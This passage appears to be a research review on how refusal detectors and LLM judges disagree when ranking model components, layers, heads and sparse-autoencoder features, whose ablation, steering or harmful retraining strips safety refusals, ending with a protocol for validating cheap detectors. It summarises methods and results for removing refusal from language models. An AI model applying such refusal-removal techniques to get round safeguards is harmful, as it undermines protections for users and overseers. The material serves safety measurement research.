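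Their data also allow a rough comparison of a first-token measure with a classifier that reads the whole response. For each model, they calculated the share of harmful prompts on which ordinary ablation would change the most likely first token. Across the eight models, that share has a Spearman correlation of only about 0.2 with the rise in fluent harmful responses, according to the HarmBench classifier. For Qwen3 4B, for example, ablation changed the first token on 96% of prompts but raised the rate of harmful responses by only five percentage points.

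Comparing interventions within one model gives a better result. For five of the models, Dang and Ngo report the first-token measure for both the ordinary and the corrected ablation. The table gives the difference between the two ablations in percentage points.

| Model | Difference in first tokens changed | Difference in fluent harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | +70.5 | +46.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +2.9 | +2.4 |
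| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +2.1 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-2 2B | −1.6 | −2.6 |

The two columns are in the same order, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. Llama Guard's filtered labels give that order too. This is some evidence for first-token scores, despite the weak correlation across models, because a component sweep also compares interventions within one model. The evidence is weak because only the Llama difference is large, and the five models don't include Gemma-2-9B, the model known to deflect.

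These interventions act after the last layer, where they can change only the choice of words. When an edit to a middle-layer component changes a response's opening, it is probably more likely to change the decision whether to refuse as well.

Evasion also affects measures of harm, because harm classifiers label evasive replies safe. According to the survey in *INSEP*, only one earlier study of defences against the removal of refusal had reported a measure of coherence, and none had reported whether replies addressed the request directly.

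The effect on refusal counts can be large. A phrase list and a judge agreed on 88% of prompts for one of the defended models mentioned earlier and 65% for the other, so their refusal rates could differ by up to 12 points for the first model and 35 for the second. The two detectors can be relied on to rank the models in the same order only if the models' refusal rates are far apart or most of the disagreements cancel.

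### Judges whose errors change direction

Language models used as judges can also have these problems. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested ten models before and after ablating a refusal direction, using 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts for each. They compared labels from ChatGPT-5, several open models and a phrase-based program. Unlike Young, they also had human labels, but only for ten prompts per model, or 200 responses in all.

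The phrase-based program counted too many refusals because it flagged stock disclaimers in harmless answers. The smaller open judges often missed refusals that were indirect or mixed with partial help. Their errors also changed with the edit. With ChatGPT-5 as the reference, the unedited SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labelled nearly all responses to harmful prompts as refusals, including many that were not. But several open judges counted too few refusals in responses from edited models.

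A judge that overcounts refusals before an edit and undercounts them after it exaggerates the edit's effect. Suppose an intervention reduces the true refusal rate from 80% to 40%. If the judge measures 95% before and 25% after, the effect appears to be 70 points instead of 40. If the judge made the same errors for every component after ablation, the components' ranking would not change. But the judge is likely to undercount most for the interventions that change the text most, so it would exaggerate some components' effects more than others.

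The study's conclusions depend on the judge. With ChatGPT-5 as the judge, models that had learned safety mainly from examples of refusals or from rewritten training data lost many of their refusals after the edit, while models trained with several methods at once kept most of theirs. A judge that labels nearly every response a refusal would have made all the training methods look about equally robust.

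Agnihotri and colleagues chose ChatGPT-5 as their main judge because its counts had a correlation of 0.98 with the human counts, compared with 0.79 for GLM-4 and 0.75 for the phrase-based program. These figures seem relevant to ranking because they compare counts for 20 original and edited models rather than labels for single responses. But the calculation puts each model's number of refusals and number of non-refusals into the same list, which can produce a high correlation even if the order is wrong. For example, suppose one judge finds four refusals in ten responses for half of the models and two in ten for the rest, and another judge finds the reverse. They rank the models in opposite orders, but the combined lists have a correlation of +0.6. The figure of 0.75 is therefore weak evidence that phrase matching ranked the edited models correctly. With a correlation of 0.98, ChatGPT-5's counts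 can differ much less from the human counts, though that figure is based on ten prompts per model.

The errors may also grow as an intervention gets stronger. Rocchetti and Ferrara, again as cited by Young, found that phrase matching and a judge disagreed more at higher strengths. Dang and Ngo's results for Gemma-2-9B suggest one reason. As they increased the strength of the ordinary ablation from 0.5 to 1.25, the share of degenerate responses rose from 1% to 83%, and the HarmBench classifier's rate of harmful responses fell from 20.8% to 6.7%. The classifier therefore ranked the strongest ablation as the least effective of those tested, whereas a phrase list would probably have ranked it as the most effective, because so little of the text still contained a refusal.

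## Layers, attention heads and features: conclusions that depend on the metric

Most claims about which components produce refusal are based on a single detector. Some studies report enough data to test whether the claim would hold with a different detector, and in a few cases it would not.

### Freezing the layers where refusal returns

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested whether the layers that patching identifies as important are also the ones to protect. They retrained six chat models on 100 harmful examples each, and the models then refused almost nothing. Next, they ran the original and retrained versions of each model on the same text, patched the retrained model by replacing its residual stream after one layer with the original's, and counted refusals. Refusal returned abruptly as they patched deeper layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal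 rate was at most 5% when they patched layer 12 and between 77% and 91% when they patched layer 15.

If harmful training removes refusal by damaging the layers up to that jump, freezing those layers during the training should preserve refusal. Lee and colleagues tested this by repeating the training with those layers frozen (18 of 32 in Llama). As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network.

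A response counted as a refusal if its first 400 characters matched a fixed set of refusal phrases and the text passed a fluency check. Llama Guard 3 separately labelled each response safe or unsafe. The table gives ranges over three training runs, each tested on 100 harmful prompts.

| Model | Refusals, nothing frozen | Refusals, layers frozen | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, layers frozen | Unsafe, control |
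|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 1–6% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0–2% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0–2% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0–1% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

Freezing the layers did not improve the refusal count for any of the six models, but it made all six less harmful by Llama Guard's ratings. Freezing layers at the other end helped much less by those ratings. Whether a researcher concludes that these layers matter more than others therefore depends on which of the two metrics they use.

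The difference comes from responses that match no refusal phrase but that Llama Guard labels safe. They made up 131 of 1,800 responses (7%) without freezing and 535 (30%) with it. Only one of the 535 was degenerate, and 360 contained a legal or ethical warning. When asked for a program to steal company data, the frozen Llama model repeated the request and added that it "is highly illegal and unethical". The phrase set includes "that would be illegal", but not this wording.

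The number of such responses rose from 24 to 161 out of 300 in OLMo 2 13B, and from 12 to 27 in Llama. Almost nothing matched the refusal phrases either way, so these increases are nearly the same as the fall in unsafe responses, which was 46 percentage points for OLMo and 5 for Llama. Measured by refusal count, the benefit appears to be near zero for both models, although the fall in unsafe responses was about nine times as large for OLMo as for Llama.

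### A contradiction or two outcomes?

The two results are compatible, because a model can stop using stock refusals without giving harmful answers. Lee and colleagues score refusal and harm separately. Across all their experiments, the two scores disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 responses, and 92% of these disagreements were safe responses with no refusal phrase.

But their conclusion that freezing does not preserve refusal depends on defining refusal by its wording. Xie and colleagues define it by content, and under that definition most of the 535 responses would probably count as refusals because they give no real help. Freezing would then have preserved roughly half of OLMo 2 13B's refusals.

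The phrase set also covers only a narrow range of refusal wording. Another response answered a request to teach cyberbullying with "No" and advice to be kind, which most readers would call a refusal. A phrase list that matched every response with a legal or ethical warning would have given a refusal rate of at least 20% in the frozen models, where Lee and colleagues found almost none. The result therefore mostly reflects two outcomes measured correctly, along with some missed refusals.

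Either detector leads to the same practical conclusion, that freezing is a poor defence against training on 100 harmful examples. The frozen models still gave unsafe answers to between 23% and 92% of the prompts, compared with at most 9% for the original models.

The refusal count can detect the role of these layers when the damage is milder. After training on five harmful examples, Llama refused 0% to 5% of prompts with nothing frozen, 16% to 24% in the control, and 91% to 96% with the identified layers frozen. At 100 examples, the count was near zero in every condition, so it could not distinguish them.

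### Two groups of layers in reverse order

In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues let the harmful training change either only the first four layers or only the last four. This compares the two groups within the same model.

| Model | Refusals, last four trained | Refusals, first four trained | Unsafe, last four trained | Unsafe, first four trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0–1% | 0–3% | 70–75% | 90–94% |
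| Tulu 3 8B | 0–1% | 0–4% | 3–28% | 77–95% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10–16% | 5–14% | 4–12% | 50–84% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 57–69% | 1–3% | 1–3% | 78–94% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1–3% | 16–30% | 0–2% | 60–74% |

For Qwen, the two measures rank the groups in opposite order. Training the last four layers removed more refusals, but training the first four produced far more unsafe answers. None of the ranges overlap, so sampling noise is an unlikely explanation. For OLMo 2 13B, training the first four layers did more damage by both measures. For Llama and Tulu, the refusal count barely separates the groups, while Llama Guard separates them clearly.

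Across all five versions of Qwen (the one with nothing frozen, the two from the previous experiment and the two here), the refusal rate and the safe rate have a Spearman correlation of 0.3 when each rate is ranked by the middle of its range. This correlation is fragile because there are only five versions and four of them refused at most 7% of the time.

A strong judge's ranking would depend on how it labelled the responses from Qwen after training on the last four layers. At least 95% of them were safe but matched no refusal phrase. These responses are probably fluent, since Llama Guard 3 labelled nearly all the repetitive text in Dang and Ngo's study harmful. If most of them object to the request or deflect it, a strong judge that defines refusal by content would produce the same ranking as Llama Guard.

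This is the clearest published case of two detectors ranking parts of a single model in opposite orders of importance. It is only indirect evidence about an ordinary component ranking, because retraining four layers changes a model far more than ablating one head, and the two detectors measured different outcomes.

### Where to read a refusal direction

*Refusal Localizes* compares layers at different depths. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* compares two places within a layer, the layer's own output and the residual stream after that output has been added. Its models include Falcon-Mamba and RWKV-6, which replace attention with a running state that they update at each token, and Zamba2, which uses both attention and a running state.

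The researchers computed a refusal direction at each place and amplified it whenever a detector flagged a prompt as harmful. With one type of jailbreak, Llama Guard 3 labelled 98% of Falcon-Mamba's responses unsafe before the intervention. The rate fell to 5% when they amplified the direction from the layer's own output, but rose to 100% with an existing method that takes the direction from the residual stream. They recommend estimating the direction from the layer's own output.

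The 100% harm rate does not show that the model complied, because only 10.5% of the responses passed a coherence check and Llama Guard labelled the broken text unsafe. If incoherent responses counted as harmless, the rate would be at most 10.5%, not far above the 5% for the other direction. The direction from the residual stream still fails, because it breaks the model.

The researchers also varied where they added the direction independently of where they computed it. When they added the same direction at the same strength in two places, Falcon-Mamba's unsafe rate was 6% in both. This is expected, because each of its layers adds its output to the residual stream. In Mistral 7B, an ordinary transformer, the rates were 15% and 23%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The direction therefore mattered more than where they added it.

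The large fall from 98% to 5% does not depend on Llama Guard. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from a different model family, measured a fall from 78% to 2%. Four judges gave the same verdict on only 72.8% of responses, but the reduction was large under each.

### A human check that corrected one condition

The same study removed refusal directions and compared the effect with removing a random direction. Two people then labelled 300 responses from across the study without knowing the model, the intervention or the judge's verdict. Individual verdicts from the judge were available only for Falcon-Mamba, so the kappa of 0.90 reported earlier applies to that model alone. For the other models, only the overall rates can be compared:

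| Model and direction removed | Compliance, Llama Guard 3 | Compliance, human raters | Responses rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV-6, refusal direction | 54.7% | 60.7% | 28 |
| RWKV-6, random direction | 32.3% | 5.9% | 17 |
| Zamba2 attention output, refusal direction | 16.7% | 14.3% | 14 |
| Zamba2 attention output, random direction | 8.9% | 6.7% | 15 |

The judge and the raters roughly agree on three of the conditions. For the random direction in RWKV-6, the judge's rate is 26 points higher than the raters'. Compared with this control, removing the refusal direction has an effect of 22 points using the judge's labels and 55 using the raters'.

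The correction could also change the order of the models. In the matching experiment on Falcon-Mamba, the judge measured an effect of 35 points, which is larger than the judge's figure for RWKV-6 but smaller than the raters' figure for RWKV-6. Comparing the judge's figure with the raters' mixes two kinds of label, though the judge agreed well with people on Falcon-Mamba.

The human figure for the random direction is one response out of 17. If the true rate were 32.3%, a result that low would occur about 1% of the time. However, the researchers excluded responses the two raters disagreed on, which were probably the hardest to classify, so the size of the correction is uncertain.

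Here the error made a real effect look smaller. The researchers would not have noticed the error from the judge's high kappa on Falcon-Mamba, because that calculation used no responses from RWKV-6.

### Attention heads

Evidence that individual heads matter for refusal comes largely from Zhou and colleagues. For each harmful prompt, they ablated the head with the highest Ships score, which measures how much ablating a head changes the model's next-token prediction. This raised the attack success rate from 4% to 64% in Llama-2 7B and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna 7B. When they ablated each of Llama-2's 1,024 heads in turn, only a small minority had much effect. The most important was in layer 2. They conclude that a few heads account for much of the model's safety.

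They measured attack success with a phrase list. After reading some outputs, they noticed that ablation had changed the models' style, so they added phrases to match. The final list has about 40 entries, including "illegal" and "unethical", so it would have matched the frozen Llama's response about stealing company data. They also counted repetitive responses and those shorter than 32 tokens as harmless.

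These changes prevent some of the errors described earlier. A head whose ablation makes the model write nonsense does not automatically rank at the top, and refusals in new wording are less likely to count as compliance. But the list also contains ordinary words such as "However" and "responsible", so it could underrate a head whose ablation produces long, qualified answers. If Zhou and colleagues mainly read the outputs for heads they already thought important, the list would also fit those heads better than the rest.

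Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the measurement with a classifier or a judge, but the effect in Llama-2 is probably too large to come from missed refusals alone. In Young's study, the phrase list missed 42% of refusals in its worst group of edited models. If Zhou and colleagues' list had missed as many, the 36% of responses it counted as harmless would imply a true refusal rate of at most 62%, so the model would still have stopped refusing at least 38% of the prompts. A strong judge would therefore probably also show that some of these heads matter, but it might rank the weaker ones quite differently.

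Besides the detector, the size of the effect depends on the prompt format and, even more, on the method of ablation. With Llama-2's official prompt format, which makes the model more cautious, ablation raised the success rate from 0% to a little over 30%. On one dataset, ablating the top-ranked head by flattening its attention raised the success rate by 63 points. When Zhou and colleagues selected and ablated a head by shrinking its output instead, the rate rose by only one point.

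Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, found that ablating heads ranked high by an attention score changed almost no refusals. Both studies counted refusals with phrase lists, so their results more likely differ because of how they chose and ablated heads than because of the detector.

### Features chosen by their effect on the first token

Research on sparse autoencoder features tests first-token scores more directly. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of choosing 20 features per prompt in Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They reversed the chosen features' activations, let the model write up to 256 tokens, and used the HarmBench classifier to check whether the model gave a harmful answer.

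One method ranked the features by their estimated effect on the first token, measured as the probability of a compliant opening, such as "Here", minus the probability of "I". Features chosen this way performed poorly on full responses. In Gemma, the highest-ranked features often related to creativity or programming syntax. Yeo and colleagues attribute this to the first token capturing too little of refusal, so that features can rank highly just by affecting the choice between two words.

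The same measure worked well after a preliminary filter. Yeo and colleagues took the ten features in each layer most similar to a refusal direction, then ranked them by their effect on the first token. This combination was the most reliable of the feature-based methods. Similarity alone worked in Llama but not in Gemma.

Yeo and colleagues chose components using a first-token score and tested them with a fuller measure, which is close to the comparison missing for refusal detectors. Their experiment suggests that first-token scores are better for choosing among plausible candidates than for searching a whole model. It does not show how well the score ranks individual features, because they tested 20 at a time. They also estimated each feature's effect from gradients instead of intervening on it separately, and that approximation may explain some of the failures.

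The two metrics seem to conflict in another of their results. Across seven categories of harmful request, they separated features that appeared in every category from features specific to some. In Llama, reversing the category-specific features lowered the probability of "I" by 0.37, compared with 0.04 for random features. But according to the HarmBench classifier, reversing them hardly ever made the model give harmful answers.

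However, the two tests used different interventions. In the test with the classifier, Yeo and colleagues held the shared features at their original values, so the category-specific features could not affect refusal through them. In the first-token test, they let the shared features change, and the activity of those features fell by about half. The difference in results could therefore come from the intervention, the metric or both.

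Yeo and colleagues chose the HarmBench classifier after seeing string matching and Llama Guard fail on edited models. In one case, the edited Llama answered a request about starting an illegal business with general advice on running a small company. The answer contains no refusal phrase, but it does not help with the request either. Yeo and colleagues give examples of these failures but no error rates, so their data do not show how much the choice of classifier affected the comparison.

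### Features that do nothing until others are gone

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, studied the same two models in more detail. For each harmful prompt, they collected features close to the refusal direction until ablating them all made the model give a harmful answer, again according to the HarmBench classifier. They then removed blocks of five features whose omission from the set barely changed the probability that the response would begin with "I". This left 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Ablating the remaining features produced harmful answers to 70% of 861 prompts in Llama and 33% in Gemma.

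In this method, the classifier tests whether the whole set of features works, but the first-token probability determines which features stay in it, and using a strong judge instead might leave different ones. Most of the remaining features had descriptions related to programming or punctuation, and only some concerned harm or violence. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the automatic descriptions may be unreliable or that the features encode general grammar. The pruning rule may also have contributed, because it favours features that affect how a sentence begins. Yeo and colleagues found similar features using a first-token measure without a filter, but this is not independent confirmation because the two groups share authors, models and methods.

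Many of the selected features (77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma) were inactive on the prompts for which they were supposed to matter. Ablating an inactive feature should have no effect, but leaving these features out of the ablation reduced the number of successful prompts from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Ablating the active features probably causes the inactive ones to become active and take over their function.

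A sweep that ablates one component at a time would miss the role of inactive backup features even with a better detector. Ablating one of these features alone leaves the response unchanged, so a phrase list, a first-token score and a strong judge would all give it a score of zero.

### Several directions for refusal

The number of refusal directions a study finds also depends on what it measures. For example, the 11 directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* are geometrically distinct but have nearly the same effect on behaviour.

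A researcher who ranked heads by projection, meaning how strongly they write along a direction, could get a different ranking for each of the 11 directions. Yet ablating any of these directions might produce nearly the same number of refusals. If the directions also led to differently worded refusals, a phrase list could create a difference that a strong judge would not find, though this is a conjecture.

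Lee and colleagues tried to restore refusal in their retrained models with a single direction taken from the original model. In Llama 3.1 8B, this restored little refusal, even though replacing the whole residual stream had worked. In OLMo 2 13B, a one-direction summary of the replacement could restore as much refusal as the full replacement. Both results rely on phrase matching to count refusals, and the freezing experiment showed that this method can miss many safe objections. The single direction may therefore have restored more safe behaviour in Llama than the count suggests.

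*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* used Llama Guard to judge Falcon-Mamba's responses to a jailbreak that asked it to play a character. Amplifying the refusal direction reduced unsafe responses from 81.5% to 30%, and suppressing a direction for the character as well reduced them to 17.5%. The same method did not work on RWKV-6 or Zamba2, so the result may be specific to Falcon-Mamba.

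### The missing comparison

None of these studies ranked the same components with both a cheap refusal detector and a strong judge, so the gap described at the start remains. The main studies of refusal components each choose components with a cheap measure, and most then test only those components with a fuller one.

| Study | Components | How the researchers chose or ranked them | How they measured the result |
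|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Layers | Phrase-matched refusals after patching | Phrase-matched refusals and Llama Guard 3 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Heads | Change in the next-token prediction or internal activations | Phrase list |
| Yeo and colleagues | Features | Similarity to a refusal direction, then first-token effect | HarmBench classifier |
| Prakash and colleagues | Features | Similarity to a refusal direction, then probability of "I" | HarmBench classifier |

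Researchers who use a better detector to test only the components chosen by a simpler one can find false positives, such as a feature that changes the first token but not the answer. They will miss any component that the simpler detector ranked too low, because they never retest it. A set of features can therefore pass the HarmBench classifier even if a strong judge would have ranked several others higher.

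Zhou and colleagues' sweep comes closest to providing the data for a direct comparison, because it produced full responses for all 1,024 heads of one model under the same kind of ablation. Labeling those responses with a strong judge would show whether the phrase list ranked the heads correctly. The result might not apply to current models, since the study is from 2024 and its model is older, but it would be the first direct measurement of how well the two rankings agree.

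## How to test a cheap detector before ranking with it

Researchers can test a detector on part of their own sweep before using it to rank components. There seems to be no published protocol for this, so the steps below combine practices from studies of edited models, LLM judges and approximate patching.

1. Apply the same intervention to every component, on the same prompts, and store the full responses.
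2. Separate degenerate responses from the rest.
3. Score refusal and harm separately.
4. Include randomly chosen components as controls.
5. Run the cheap detector on everything, then have a strong judge score the highest-ranked components and a random sample of the others.
6. Label responses by hand within each intervention that the conclusion depends on.
7. Report how far the top components in the two rankings overlap, with an interval.

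### Sorting the responses

The first check is for degenerate text, because detectors can disagree about it almost completely, as the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3 did on Gemma-2-9B. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* sorts responses in a fixed order that would also suit a component sweep. A response is degenerate if it is empty, repetitive or mostly unprintable. Otherwise, it is a refusal if WildGuard labels it one, and compliance if not. Compliant responses are then split into those that ended naturally and those that reached the token limit. Each component's refusal rate should appear next to its share of degenerate responses, so readers can see when an ablation has simply broken the model. A strong judge should also rate coherence, because tests for repetition miss nonsense that doesn't repeat.

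Harm should be scored separately from refusal because many responses are neither refusals nor harmful. Young found that among the larger edited models' responses that WildGuard did not label refusals, the HarmBench classifier labelled 75.1% harmful. A test of a cheap refusal detector should therefore compare it only with the judge's refusal labels.

### Random components as controls

Sampling noise can make inert components seem to matter, so researchers should ablate randomly chosen heads to see how large an effect a head can show without having a special role in refusal. The control should match the intervention, so a single head should be compared with a random head from the same layer, a group with a random set of equal size, and a direction with a random direction.

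Controls also test the detector. The judge error in the RWKV-6 experiment described earlier was discovered because the study included a random direction as a control and human raters labelled the responses it produced.

### A two-stage screen

Suppose a model has 1,024 attention heads, as Llama-2 7B does, and a researcher ablates each one on 100 prompts, producing 102,400 responses. A cheap detector scores all of them. A strong judge then scores the 10,000 responses from the 50 heads the detector ranked highest and 50 drawn at random from the other 974.

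Patching research has used similar designs for years. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component without a separate run for each. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, used it as a filter, then patched components one at a time in descending order of estimated effect. These checks reveal components that the filter ranked too high, but not those it ranked too low.

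If a phrase list ranks an important head 300th and the judge scores only the top 50, the researcher will miss that head. Having the judge also score 50 random heads from the remaining 974 gives the researcher a chance to find such heads. Suppose a head counts as important if ablating it lowers the judged refusal rate by at least ten percentage points. If two of the 50 random heads meet that threshold, the best estimate is that about 39 of the 974 do, so the phrase list has failed as a screen.

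Finding no important heads among the 50 random ones is less informative, because as many as 55 of the 974 could still be important, at 95% confidence. If the screen had missed exactly ten, the random group would include at least one of them only 41% of the time. Testing 50 random heads can therefore reveal that a screen fails often, but it cannot show that the screen found every important head.

Kramár and colleagues describe a more sensitive check. The researcher patches many random subsets of the remaining components and, for each component, compares the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. If effects add up, the difference estimates that component's effect, and the method gives an upper bound on the largest effect the filter missed. Refusal may violate that assumption, since heads that back each other up have little effect when patched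 alone and a large one when patched together. Even then, the check would be useful if it found a subset of seemingly inert heads with a strong combined effect.

The random group also shows how the detector behaves on typical components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measured 256 neurons per layer exactly and used some of those measurements to correct the gradient estimates for the rest. In Gemma-2-9B, a correction based on a representative sample reduced the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with spending the same computing time on exact measurements of the neurons with the largest estimates. When they based the correction on the top-ranked neurons alone, the error rose in eight of nine settings across three models. Corrections that reduced the average error did not always improve recall of the ten largest effects.

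A third group can consist of heads where the detector is likely to fail. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) screen all heads with gradients, flag those whose estimates look unreliable and correct only those. Their reliability score is derived from the gradient approximation and has no direct equivalent for refusal detectors. Researchers could instead flag heads on which a phrase list and a first-token score disagree, or whose ablation changes answer length. They should analyse flagged heads separately from the random group, which has to stay representative.

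### What the judge costs

*GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists OpenAI's frontier model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens as of mid-November. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), batch processing halves the price, but users cannot turn off the model's reasoning, so even a one-word verdict uses extra output tokens. The table assumes 1,000 input tokens per verdict for the request, the response and the grading instructions.

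| Output tokens per verdict | 10,000 responses | 10,000, batch | 102,400 responses | 102,400, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $160 | $80 | $1,640 | $820 |
| 1,000 | $480 | $240 | $4,920 | $2,460 |

At these prices, many research groups could afford to judge every head and skip the screen, provided that the judge does not refuse to grade harmful text. The screen matters more for sparse autoencoder features, because testing 65,536 features from one layer on 100 prompts each would cost about $52,000 to $157,000 in batch mode.

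Screening with a first-token score instead of a phrase list would also reduce the number of responses to generate from 102,400 (up to 52 million tokens) to the 10,000 that go to the judge.

### Correcting the observed rate

If researchers know a detector's error rates, they can rearrange the earlier formula to recover the true refusal rate:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

where *q* is the observed rate. In the worked example, ablating component A gave an observed rate of 0.62, with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.5. The corrected rate is 0.12 / 0.4 = 0.30, which puts A back ahead of B at 0.50. The error rates must come from the same intervention, because the other components' *f* of 0.1 would leave A below B.

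The correction also becomes unstable as *s* approaches *f*, because it divides every error by the difference between them. In the table below, the true rate is 0.30 and *s* is 0.9 throughout. The standard error reflects only the sampling of 100 prompts, and the last column shows the corrected rate when the estimate of *f* is 0.03 too high.

| *f* | *s* − *f* | Observed rate | Standard error of corrected rate | Corrected rate if *f* is 0.03 too high |
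|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

At *f* = 0.85, the same small mistake gives a corrected rate of −0.75. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a real case in which an LLM judge checking the work of transaction agents caught only about a fifth of known defect types, and in one setting reported no defects. When a detector this weak reports zero defects, no correction can recover the true rate.

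In the two-stage design, the judge already provides refusal rates for 100 heads, so the correction is useful mainly for the other 924. The researcher can estimate *s* and *f* from the random group, but should check whether they vary between heads in that group by more than chance would explain. If they do, applying the average values to every head may make the ranking worse.

This happened in Fiedler's comparison, where a judge ranked Qwen above Gemma on biology questions even though Gemma's true lead was 4.8 percentage points.

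| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference (PPI++) | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

Using shared error rates more than doubled the mistake. Using separate rates removed most of the bias, but the interval was too wide to be useful because *s* − *f* was only about 0.09 for Gemma. The last method gave the right order but still overstated the lead.

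### Hand labels within each intervention

A detector's average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. *AI Security Leaderboard* compared its automated evaluator with human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts and found 89.0% agreement. But the evaluator missed 33% of successful jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. In an example from *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a judge reports average attack success rates of 0.60 and 0.46 for two systems that differ only in how accurately the judge scores them.

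Pooling labels across interventions would hide the same problem in a component sweep, so each intervention needs its own sample. The labellers should not know which component was ablated or what the detectors decided. With 50 labels per intervention, a researcher could estimate a judge's error rate of 10% to within about eight percentage points. Covering all 100 judged heads would take 5,000 labels, so it may be more practical to label 50 responses for each of the six top heads and four random ones, which takes 500.

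Labellers can also concentrate on responses where detectors disagree. Young proposes that auditors of edited models label 100 responses on which two judges, or a judge and a phrase list, disagree, and 50 on which they agree, for each pair of older and newer models. The first sample would measure the error rate among disagreements to within about six percentage points if that rate is near 10%, and to within ten points if it is 50%. The second sample would help check whether the detectors make the same mistakes. Young did not carry out this audit in the study.

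The audit would be better than having no human labels, but it is too small to measure how error rates differ between models. Each of the four main pairs in Young's study has eight edited models, so 100 disagreements would give 12 or 13 per model, with a margin of about 17 points at an error rate of 10%. Even if 50 agreements contained no mistakes, the error rate among agreements could be as high as 5.8%. The phrase list and WildGuard agreed on 72% of responses from the edited models, so shared errors could affect up to about 4% of those responses.

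Anyone who oversamples disagreements, or balances the sample between flagged and unflagged responses, has to weight the results back to the true proportions.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many cheap labels with a few trusted ones, without estimating *s* or *f*. In the method's original paper, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average as

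estimate = cheap rate over all responses − average of (cheap label − trusted label) over the labelled sample

Suppose a phrase list flags 62% of 1,000 responses from one edited model. In a separate random sample of 100 from the same model, it flags 62 and human readers find 30 refusals. The list is 32 points too high on the sample, so the estimate is 62% − 32% = 30%. The formula has no division by *s* − *f*, so it does not break down when the detector is poor. Its 95% interval is

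estimate ± 1.96 √(*V*₁/*n* + *V*₂/*N*)

where *V*₁ is the variance of the difference between cheap and trusted labels, *V*₂ is the variance of the cheap labels, *n* is the number of trusted labels and *N* is the number of other responses. With *N* much larger than *n*, the width depends mostly on *V*₁, which is small if the detector is usually right.

With a poor detector, this interval can be wider than one from the trusted labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by weighting the detector's labels according to how informative they are. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for a true refusal rate of 0.30, 100 trusted labels and 1,000 other responses.

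| Detector | Trusted labels alone | Original method | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0.9, *f* = 0.1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| *s* = 0.9, *f* = 0.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 4.3 |

With the better detector, PPI++ makes 100 trusted labels worth about 220. With the worse one, the cheap labels add very little.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies the method to an LLM judge, using a small set of human labels to correct the LLM's ratings of search results. It tests the approach on a public benchmark and in a live comparison of two systems. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of trusted labels a study needs. It warns that researchers who treat predictions as trusted labels plan samples that are too small.

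In a sweep with 100 prompts per head, the phrase list adds nothing once the judge has labelled all 100 responses. The method is more useful for combining the judge's plentiful labels with a smaller set of trusted human labels. The human labels must cover a random sample of responses from the same intervention, so testing many heads requires a lot of human labelling. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) addresses this by estimating many averages together, so that each estimate also uses information from the others. It aims for a low average squared error across all the estimates, which may not give the best ordering of the top heads.

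### Reporting the overlap

Researchers can find an interval for top-*k* overlap by bootstrapping the prompts. They draw 100 prompts at random with replacement, use the same draw for every head and both detectors, recompute the two rankings and record the overlap. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the overlaps gives an approximate interval. Fiedler recommends the same kind of paired resampling for comparing models.

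The agreement between the judge's rankings on two halves of the prompts is a useful benchmark. If the two top tens share only seven heads, an overlap of seven between the detector and the judge is no reason to reject the detector. If the judge has scored only 100 of the 1,024 heads, the measured overlap is an upper limit, because an unscored head might belong in the judge's top ten.

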